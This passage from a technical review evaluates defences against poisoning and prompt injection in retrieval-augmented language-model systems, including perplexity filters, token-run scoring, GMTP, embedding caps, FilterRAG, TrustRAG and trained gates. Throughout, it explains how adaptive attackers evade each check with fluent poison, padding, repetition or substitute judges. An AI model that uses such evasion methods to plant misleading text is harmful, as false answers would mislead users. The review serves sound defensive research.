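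Against Adversarial Decoding, the judge did only slightly better than random flagging, which would flag 80% of the clean passages to catch 80% of the poisoned ones. The attacker had no access to GPT-4o while writing the text and used a much smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as a substitute judge. Text that passed the small model's check also passed GPT-4o's, so keeping the judge secret would not have protected the defender.

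The percentages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so Zhang and colleagues may have used as few as 30 clean passages. If so, the two perplexity results differ by a single passage, and the judge's actual false positive rate on BEAST could be almost 10%. But the gap between 0% and 63.3% is too large to be due to chance.

Making the text readable made the attack slightly less successful against Contriever, where a BEAST document ranked first for 24.0% of queries and an Adversarial Decoding document for 18.4%. Against GTE-Qwen2, a newer retriever, each ranked first for 7.0%.

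Zhang and colleagues also checked whether their readability score matched human opinion. They generated texts at seven levels of the score and asked GPT-4o and three student volunteers to rate them from 0 to 5. From the lowest level to the highest, the average human rating rose from 1.55 to 4.22 and GPT-4o's from 0.30 to 3.55. At the level the attack aimed for, the averages were 3.92 for people and 2.10 for GPT-4o. An attacker who optimises for such a score therefore also produces text that people find easier to read, but that text can still carry a false claim or a hidden instruction.

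The perplexity filter did even worse on prompts written to make a chatbot misbehave. To catch 80% of them, it had to flag at least 99% of ordinary prompts, because it ranked the attack prompts as cleaner than ordinary ones. The readability judge had to flag at most 25% of ordinary prompts to catch the same share. Alon and Kamfonas had found that ordinary prompts often have high perplexity, so an attacker who lowers a prompt's perplexity can easily make it look cleaner than most of them.

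### How much a tighter limit weakens an attack

Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, measured an attack's success under several perplexity limits. The attack edits a genuine passage on the target question's topic, then adds a sentence containing the attacker's false answer. Qian made one poisoned document for each of 3,452 questions from Natural Questions and added them to a corpus of 361,000 passages. Contriever retrieved passages, and Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the answers. Clean passages had a mean GPT-2 perplexity of 28.4.

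| Perplexity limit | Mean perplexity of the poison | Poison in the top ten | Answers endorsing the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 53.7 | 87.9% | 59.1% |
| 50 | 32.4 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 30 | 24.7 | 76.3% | 49.2% |

Tightening the perplexity limit from 80 to 30 made the poisoned passages more predictable than the average clean passage, yet the attack kept about five-sixths of its effect on the answers. Given the mean and a standard deviation of 12.7, a limit of 30 would also probably flag roughly 40% of clean passages. A limit of 50 is more realistic because it flags slightly less than 5% of clean text, but lowering the limit from 80 to 50 reduced the attack's success by less than two percentage points.

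Qian took the documents written to stay below a perplexity of 50 and scored them again with a separate program, as a defender would. A filter with a threshold of 50 flagged 8.7% of them. In principle it should have flagged none, but small differences in how the two programs divided and tokenised the text put some documents over the limit. An attacker could avoid this by aiming a little lower. Even without that precaution, the filter flagged poisoned text at less than twice the rate of clean text.

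Switching to another scoring model would not have helped the defender much. Qian rescored a sample of 500 documents with Llama-2-7B and found that 91.3% of those accepted under the GPT-2 limit also passed a Llama-2 threshold. An attacker can therefore test documents on a different model from the one the filter uses and still expect most of them to pass.

Some attackers don't need to optimise the wording. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a January 2026 test, repetition alone gave malicious documents lower GPT-2 perplexity than clean text.

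### What human readers notice

Passing a perplexity filter helps an attacker less if people can still spot the text. Qian asked ten annotators with experience in language-processing research to rate how suspicious 600 documents were, 150 of each of four kinds. A document counted as flagged if its combined rating was at least 4 out of 5.

| Document | Fluency (out of 5) | Suspiciousness (out of 5) | Flagged |
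|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.52 | 1.42 | 7.3% |
| SilentRetrieval | 4.03 | 1.94 | 14.7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 2.83 | 3.58 | 56.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues' attack | 1.87 | 4.24 | 83.3% |

The annotators flagged 22 of the SilentRetrieval documents and 11 of the clean ones. This difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.064), so it doesn't establish that people can tell the two apart. It doesn't show that they can't, either, because the annotators were twice as likely to flag the poisoned documents and scored them worse on every rating. A test with more documents might well find a significant difference.

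As a filter, the annotators had a true positive rate of 14.7% and a false positive rate of 7.3%, which are too poor for finding rare poison in a large corpus. The annotators also knew they were judging suspiciousness, whereas someone reading a search result usually has no reason to be on guard.

The 56.7% rate at which people flagged *PoisonedRAG* needs some caution. Qian's version of the attack had a mean GPT-2 perplexity of 413, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary English that Kumar and Sahaym scored. People would probably flag that more fluent version less often.

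In a smaller study, Qian showed 50 passages from each attack to three volunteers with experience editing Wikipedia. The volunteers judged that 78% of the SilentRetrieval passages would probably survive an initial review, compared with 34% for *PoisonedRAG* and 12% for Zhong and colleagues' attack. Nobody submitted the passages to Wikipedia, where reviewers would also see the account's history and could check the claims.

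### Whether raising the attacker's costs is enough

Defenders can argue that a filter is worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it, because it stops people who reuse published gibberish attacks and constrains other attackers. The constraint can be severe in some settings. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Morris and colleagues in which attack success rates on several language tasks fell by more than 70% once the altered text had to be grammatical and keep its original meaning. But a poisoner has more freedom, because a planted passage doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an existing text.

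Evading the filter appears to take little extra computing time. Adversarial Decoding takes less than two minutes per document on one graphics processor. In Qian's comparison, a SilentRetrieval document took 15 minutes. Zhong and colleagues' gibberish took eight minutes, but another attack, Joint-GCG, took 35 and produced text with a perplexity of 156, so natural text isn't always slower to make. If a graphics processor costs $2 an hour, 15 minutes costs 50 cents. The ordinary attack in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* costs as little as 21 cents per target query, and repeating its text adds almost nothing to that. An attacker who asks a chatbot to write a false passage doesn't have to optimise anything.

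A second model that reorders the results after reading the question and each passage together hindered the attack more. Qian's attack needed 42 minutes per document instead of 15 to adapt to it, and the poisoned text reached the top ten results for 79.4% of questions instead of 84.6%. This is still a small obstacle for an attacker targeting only a few questions.

An attacker may need more passages if they have to read naturally. Zhong and colleagues' ten gibberish passages reached Contriever's top 20 for 98% of unseen questions. Under Qian's perplexity limit, a document written for one question reached the top ten 84.6% of the time, but the rate fell to 76.3% for a document written for two questions and 58.4% for one written for five. The experiments differ in other ways, and Qian didn't repeat the test without the limit, so the fluency requirement may not fully explain the difference. If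 it explains much of it, a filter could force an attacker who wants to reach thousands of questions to plant thousands of passages, which are harder to post unnoticed.

An attacker with one target can easily offset the filter by planting more passages. Planting three passages per question instead of one raised the share of answers endorsing the false claim from 57.5% to 69.2%, a larger increase than Qian got by relaxing the perplexity limit from 50 to 80.

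The filter may also push attackers towards text that people are less likely to notice. Qian's annotators flagged 83.3% of the gibberish, so on a wiki with active editors the filter mostly removes text that they would have deleted anyway. The filter is more useful for a corpus that nobody reads, such as a large web crawl.

Making attacks harder is therefore a good reason to run a lenient filter but a poor reason to run a strict one. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's test, a threshold that flagged no clean passages was enough to stop the ordinary attack. Each tightening of the filter discards more genuine text and lowers an adaptive attacker's success rate by only a few points.

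## Finer scores and the checks to run beside them

Several refinements score smaller parts of a passage, so that the surrounding text doesn't average out a short run of gibberish. They catch insertions that whole-passage perplexity misses, but nearly all of them still work only when some part of the text is improbable. To catch fluent poisoned text, a defender needs other information, such as the question, the retriever's embeddings or the passage's source.

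### Scoring short windows

The windowed filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* splits a chatbot prompt into ten-token chunks and flags the prompt if any chunk's perplexity is above the threshold. Windowing made little difference against ordinary optimised prompts, since a whole-prompt filter already caught almost all of them. It helped against prompts also optimised for low perplexity, which nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter but passed the windowed one only about 20% of the time.

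The best window length depends on the length of the attack string, which the defender doesn't know. When the optimised string shrank from 20 tokens to ten, the share of prompts that passed the windowed filter rose from 17% to 32%, and the shorter string was also better at making the chatbot comply. A ten-token window worked best on average across strings of five, ten and 20 tokens.

Checking more windows increases the chance of a false positive. The windowed filter flagged 8.9% of AlpacaEval's everyday instructions, while the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3%. The risk grows with passage length. If a clean window has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, a passage with ten independent windows has a 1% chance of a false flag, and one with 100 has a 9.5% chance. A defender should therefore set thresholds using the highest-scoring window in each clean passage, with separate thresholds for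 short and long passages.

Averaging over a whole passage can hide a short insertion. In an invented example, a 200-token passage contains 20 consecutive tokens of gibberish with an average negative log-likelihood of 9 nats, and its other 180 tokens average 3.3. The passage mean is (180 × 3.3 + 20 × 9) / 200 = 3.87 nats, a perplexity of 48. The thresholds below assume normally distributed scores, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for the log-perplexity of clean passages and 3 for single tokens, as in the earlier examples.

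| Score | Typical clean passage | Passage with gibberish | Threshold for 1% false positives | Share of such passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole passage | 27 | 48 | 69 | about 17% |
| Ratio between the perplexities of the two halves | 1 | 3.1 | 3.0 | about half |
| Highest perplexity of ten 20-token windows | 76 | 8,100 | 280 | nearly all |

If the gibberish is split evenly between two windows, each has a perplexity of about 470, still above the threshold. Real token scores have a longer tail than a normal distribution, so the window threshold would have to be higher in practice. The extra scores add almost no compute, because one run of GPT-2 gives the log-probabilities for all of them.

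Windows should also help against an attacker who repeats odd text to lower its average, because the highest window still shows the first copy.

### Finding runs of improbable tokens

A fixed window can cut an insertion in two or mix it with clean text. Hu, Wu and colleagues, in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, avoid this by labelling each token as normal (c = 0) or suspect (c = 1). Their algorithm chooses the labels that minimise

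Σ [−(1 − cᵢ) log p₀(i) − cᵢ log p₁(i)] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ

p₀ is the language model's probability for the token, and p₁ is its probability if all printable symbols were equally likely. The penalty λ applies each time the label changes, which favours unbroken runs of the same label, and μ applies to every token labelled suspect. The language model can be as small as the smallest GPT-2 and processes the text only once. The algorithm then finds the best labels in time proportional to the length of the text.

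A run of m tokens in the middle of a passage is worth labelling as suspect if

m × (L − U − μ) > 2λ

where L is the run's average negative log-likelihood under the language model and U is the same figure for the uniform distribution. Suppose U is 8 nats, λ is 4 and μ is 0. A lone surname at 12 nats gives 4 on the left, which is less than 8, so it stays normal. Five such tokens in a row give 20 and become suspect. The method therefore tolerates isolated rare words, but it would also miss trigger words scattered through a text. Serial numbers and strings of chemical names can form suspect runs in clean text.

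The comparison of p₀ with p₁ is a likelihood ratio that uses the uniform distribution as a crude model of the poison. Other second models can correct other errors, such as flagging clean text for its specialist vocabulary. A drug summary might average 4.5 nats per token under GPT-2, a perplexity of 90, which is high enough for the whole-passage filter to flag it. If its tokens average 9 nats when scored only by how common they are, context makes them 4.5 nats easier to predict. For token-swapped text, context might lower the average only from 9.5 nats to 9. The size of this drop could separate specialist vocabulary from disorder, but it would not expose fluent poison, which context also makes much easier to predict.

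### Comparing two halves of a passage

The filter in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* compares the perplexities of a passage's two halves and tests for similarity to the question. It also checks the higher of the two perplexities to catch passages that are gibberish throughout, because their halves may differ very little.

These are the detection rates for *PoisonedRAG* passages:

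| Filter | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-passage perplexity | 59% | 41% | 58% |
| Windowed perplexity | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Two halves | 89% | 71% | 65% |
| Two halves and similarity to the question | 96% | 94% | 92% |

The attacker in this study knows the retriever's parameters, so the passages probably began with optimised tokens and continued in fluent prose. Comparing the two halves of a passage is well suited to detecting that pattern, but the two-halves test alone clearly outperformed windows on only one dataset, Natural Questions.

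The combined results are hard to accept. On MS MARCO, the similarity test alone caught 20% of the poisoned passages and the two-halves tests caught 65%. The full method flags whatever any of its tests flags, so it could catch at most 85% of the same passages, not the reported 92%. The false positive rates are also doubtful. Leaving out the maximum test reportedly raised the rate on Natural Questions from 2.8% to 40%, but removing a test cannot add flags. The 9.8% that Kumar and Sahaym measured is a safer guide to how much clean text the method flags.

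The study also had GPT-4 and human annotators rewrite the poison, and the filter reportedly still caught 92% to 99% of it. But neither used the filter's scores to guide the rewriting, so this is weak evidence of how well the filter would work against an adaptive attacker, who could check that both halves score as normal before posting.

### Masking the words that matter to retrieval

*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* looks only at the tokens that most affect a document's similarity to the question. An attacker who optimises a document for retrieval has to put the effort into those tokens, so they are a good place to look for unnatural wording. For each retrieved document, the method works as follows:

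1. Compute the gradient of the similarity score with respect to each token's embedding, and keep up to ten tokens with the largest gradients.
2. Hide each of these tokens and ask BERT how probable the original token is in that position. BERT is a masked language model, which predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides.
3. Average the five lowest probabilities.
4. Remove the document if this average is less than a tenth of the typical value for clean, relevant documents.

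With the DPR retriever, the average was below 0.1% for poisoned documents and about 14% to 34% for clean ones. GMTP improved most on perplexity for text from Adversarial Decoding, which is designed to produce readable wording. With Contriever as the retriever, a GPT-2 threshold of 200 removed 87% of the retrieved copies on Natural Questions, 67% on HotpotQA and only 2% on MS MARCO, while GMTP removed 97% to 100%. However, the attack used only five poisoned documents, retrieved repeatedly for different questions, so these percentages don't show how well GMTP would handle a wide variety of readable poison.

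GMTP also worsened search results, as measured by nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. With Contriever and no attack, GMTP lowered the score from 0.444 to 0.402 on Natural Questions and from 0.468 to 0.332 on MS MARCO, while the perplexity filter hardly changed it. The reported false positive rate was only about 5%, but relevant documents can contain rare, important words that BERT fails to restore.

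GMTP depends on the attacker having optimised the text. When *PoisonedRAG* documents contained only one optimised token, it removed 50% to 70% of them, depending on the dataset. According to the study, GMTP may struggle with ordinary false documents that have no optimised tokens, but the study didn't test any. The gradients also depend on the question, so a system can't compute this score in advance the way it can compute perplexity.

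### Lines of code

Attackers can poison the training data of code-writing models with dead code, such as a loop whose condition can never be true, which has no effect on what the program does. ONION is a poor fit for code because it deletes one word at a time, which leaves the rest of such a loop in place.

Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, score whole lines instead. Let P(i) be the perplexity of a program, together with its description, after deleting line i, and let S be the sum of these values over all n lines. The score for a line is

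score(i) = [S − P(i)] / (n − 1)

The method flags any line that scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above the program's mean. S and n are the same for every line, so the line whose removal lowers perplexity most gets the highest score. The method is in effect ONION applied to lines instead of words, with a threshold that adapts to each program.

Tsai and colleagues tested it on four collections of short Python programs, with dead code in 5% of the programs. Its AUC was 0.80, against 0.61 for the best version of ONION. Its F1 score, which gives equal weight to the share of poison caught and the share of flags that are correct, was 0.28. ONION's versions averaged 0.09 to 0.14, hardly better than the score of about 0.095 from flagging every program.

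An F1 of 0.28 is still low. If the method caught every poisoned program, about five in six flagged programs would be clean. A short program will often have one line 1.5 standard deviations above its mean by chance. The method is more useful for locating dead code in a program known to contain it, with a reported accuracy of 85%. When Tsai and colleagues used a search algorithm to find dead code that would evade detection, the method's F1 fell to 0.19 on one of the collections.

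### Flagging text that is too predictable

All these scores treat predictable text as safe. A two-sided threshold also flags text with unusually low perplexity, which could catch repeated text and some poisoned passages written by language models.

DEJA's poison on FiQA was tightly clustered, mostly at lower perplexity than the clean text. Flagging every passage below the middle of that cluster would catch half the poison, along with about 20% of the clean passages. A threshold low enough to flag only 1% of clean text would probably catch almost none of the poison, because some clean passages are even more predictable.

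A lower threshold also flags more honest text as more honest authors use language models. Suppose it flags 2% of human writing and 60% of model-written text. If language models wrote 5% of the honest passages in a corpus, the filter would flag 4.9% of honest text. If they wrote 30%, it would flag 19.4%. A defender should therefore measure the model-written share of the corpus and recalibrate as it changes. For repeated text, removing the repeats and scoring what remains is simpler.

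### Capping the length of embeddings

Some checks don't read the text at all. Retrievers such as Contriever score a passage by

similarity = (length of question embedding) × (length of passage embedding) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. One passage can't point in the same direction as many different questions, so an attack aimed at many questions has to make the passage's embedding long. Zhong and colleagues shorten any embedding longer than a limit α by multiplying it by α divided by its length. (The formula printed in their paper has the fraction upside down.)

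Suppose the question's embedding has length 1. A clean passage of length 1.5 and cosine 0.7 scores 1.05, and gibberish of length 3 and cosine 0.4 beats it with 1.2. With a cap of 1.75, the gibberish scores only 0.7. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect on Contriever with Natural Questions:

| Cap on length | Attack success | Questions with a relevant passage in the top 20, no attack |
|---|---|---|
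| None | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| All embeddings the same length | 0.0% | 49.8% |

Capping embedding length at 1.75 stopped nearly all of the attack and lowered retrieval accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Discarding documents with long embeddings harms retrieval more. In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, a filter that did this with Contriever embeddings lowered nDCG@10 on HotpotQA from 0.604 to 0.383 when there was no attack.

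The cap is less useful for other retrievers. With DPR, the same kind of filter removed no more than 2% of *PoisonedRAG* documents, while with Contriever it removed all of them. A cap is also weaker against more capable attacks, such as Ben-Tov and Sharif's, and against a passage written for one question, which can closely match that question's direction.

### Comparing a passage with the question

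Poison written for a particular question often repeats the words of the question and the false answer. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turned this into a filter called FilterRAG. A small language model first answers the question using only the passage being checked. The filter then computes

density = (occurrences in the passage of words related to the question or that answer) / (number of different words in the passage)

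and removes the passage if the density is 0.2 or more. A passage with 40 different words and ten related occurrences has a density of 0.25, so the filter removes it. An article with 200 different words and 15 related occurrences has a density of 0.075 and passes.

These results are for MS MARCO with GPT-4 writing the answers:

| Density threshold | Poisoned share of the passages used | Correct answers |
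|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82.5% | 17.3% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 76.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 84.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 62.4% |

A threshold of 0.2 almost restored the 85.1% accuracy of a system with no poisoned text, but a stricter threshold removed too many clean passages. A version that feeds density, perplexity and two other measurements into a trained classifier reached 84.9%, slightly better than the 0.2 threshold.

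The test favoured the filter. Edemacu and colleagues used only the *PoisonedRAG* attack, and for each question they gave the filter two poisoned and two clean passages, of which the system needed two. An attacker could probably lower the density by padding the passage with unrelated prose. A short, direct and correct answer may also score as high as a poisoned passage.

A simpler check removes retrieved documents that contain a near copy of the user's question. In *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), this kept the success rate of three existing attacks below 12% on every dataset and model tested, with little effect on clean accuracy. When the attacks used a paraphrase of the question, a language model that checked for paraphrases kept their success rate to about 8% or less on HotpotQA. Both versions miss documents that don't restate the question. The paper's own attack avoids restating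 it and still succeeded 73% of the time against the language-model check. The check may also be a bad idea for forums and help pages, where honest pages often have the user's question as their title.

The filter could also give the scoring model the question first and measure how much that raises the passage's likelihood. Poison written for the question should gain a lot, but so should a good answer. The filter could therefore make search results worse, as a classifier given both the query and the passage did on MS MARCO.

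### Comparing retrieved passages with one another

An attacker who plants several passages for one question often makes them similar. TrustRAG, a defence from 2025, groups the retrieved passages by their embeddings and shared wording, removes suspiciously tight groups, and then checks what remains against the language model's own knowledge.

In tests reported in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, TrustRAG caught at least 92% of the poisoned text but also removed 52% to 74% of the clean passages. Even without an attack, it removed 21% to 47% of them. Clean passages about the same event resemble one another, so similarity is weak evidence of poisoning.

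Removing clean documents does the most damage when the model can't answer from memory. Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events, with no poison in the corpus. TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, close to the 3.3% that the model reached with no documents. On HotpotQA, where the model could answer 37.2% of questions without retrieval, accuracy fell only from 49.1% to 43.7%. A defence that seems harmless on an old benchmark can therefore badly damage a system that people use to look up new information.

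Evading one check can make poisoned text easier to detect with another. To beat TrustRAG, Jung and colleagues' attack changes words so that its documents no longer form a tight group. Those documents have an average GPT-2 perplexity of about 400, while Qian's clean passages averaged 28.4, so a perplexity filter should catch many of the poisoned documents.

### Trained gates

A defender can also train a model to judge passages directly, but such classifiers are weak on unfamiliar attacks, which is a reason to test general-purpose ones. Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026) did this in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*. Decision models return a score for each allowed answer to a fixed question, without generating text. They used these scores to judge whether a page gives instructions to an AI and whether it is filler or written to mislead.

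In the first experiment, a language model answered questions using web pages that contained planted instructions. The attack succeeded on 27.9% of queries when the only defence was a warning in the prompt. Removing hidden page elements, normalising characters and asking for citations lowered this to 13.6%, and adding a 4-billion-parameter gate called Kev lowered it to 5.7%. Kev wrongly flagged four of 186 harmless pages that gave instructions to human readers. On plain text, Kev separated attack passages from the rest with an AUC of 0.87, compared with about 0.7 for a perplexity filter, though Ghadamyari and Habibi describe that filter as weak as implemented.

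An attacker who could see Kev's scores got every rewritten page under a strict threshold, but the attack then succeeded only 3.5% of the time. Instructions that no longer seemed to address an AI usually failed. A false claim doesn't have this weakness, because it can mislead a model without telling it to do anything.

In the second experiment, Ghadamyari and Habibi examined where to put the filter. For each of 200 queries, they mixed 10 genuine passages with 20 pages of model-written clickbait.

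| Filter | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Applied to the top ten results | 23% |
| Applied to all 30 candidates before choosing the top ten | 83% |
| No clickbait in the pool | 84% |

Filtering only the top ten documents left an average of 0.8 per query. Any accurate filter, including one based on perplexity, would do the same, so a system that filters at query time should retrieve more candidates than it needs. Kev's success here also depended on the poison being clickbait, which is easier to recognise than a serious page with one false fact.

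### Where a passage came from

An author's identity, an account's age and a page's history can separate passages whose wording looks the same, and can make a perplexity filter's flags far more useful. Suppose new accounts wrote all ten poisoned passages in the earlier Natural Questions example, but only 1% of the corpus. If the defender reviews only flagged passages from new accounts, the number of clean passages to review falls from about 26,800 to 268, and the share of correct flags rises from 0.04% to 3.6%.

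The gain disappears if the attacker takes over an old account or buys an established website. Distrusting new accounts also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, and a corpus copied from the web may not record who wrote what. The source and date of a passage can be hard to recover later, so they are worth storing when the passage enters the corpus.

### An order for the checks

The checks that take the least compute can run on every passage as it enters the corpus. Checks that depend on the question can run only after a user asks it, so they should cover a few dozen candidates at most.

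| Check | Work required | Poison it catches best | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, duplicates and hidden text | Almost none | Mass posting, invisible instructions | Trusted or stolen accounts |
| Cap on embedding length | Almost none | Gibberish aimed at many questions | Attacks on retrievers such as DPR |
| Passage, window and token-run scores | One run of a small model per passage | Token-swapped passages and gibberish insertions | Fluent poison |
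| Trained gate | 76 milliseconds per passage for Kev | Instructions to an AI, clickbait | Sober false claims |
| Search for the question's wording | One text comparison per candidate | Passages that copy the question | Poison that doesn't restate it |
| GMTP | Gradients and up to ten BERT predictions per candidate | Text optimised for the retriever | Ordinary false documents |
| FilterRAG | One generated answer per candidate | Short passages that repeat a false answer | Padded passages |

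Character normalisation should come before any scoring but never be the only step. Ghadamyari and Habibi found that instructions broken up with invisible characters succeeded on only one of 109 pages, because the characters disrupted the language model too. Once normalisation removed the characters, the instructions succeeded on 35.

If a defender discards every passage that any check flags, the false positives from all the checks add up. The defender can instead discard only extreme gibberish and send passages with weaker flags to a slower check, such as a language model or a person. But the faster checks don't flag fluent poison, so it would never reach the slower one. When a wrong answer could do serious harm, the system should run the slower checks on every passage it is about to use and compare important claims with a trusted source.
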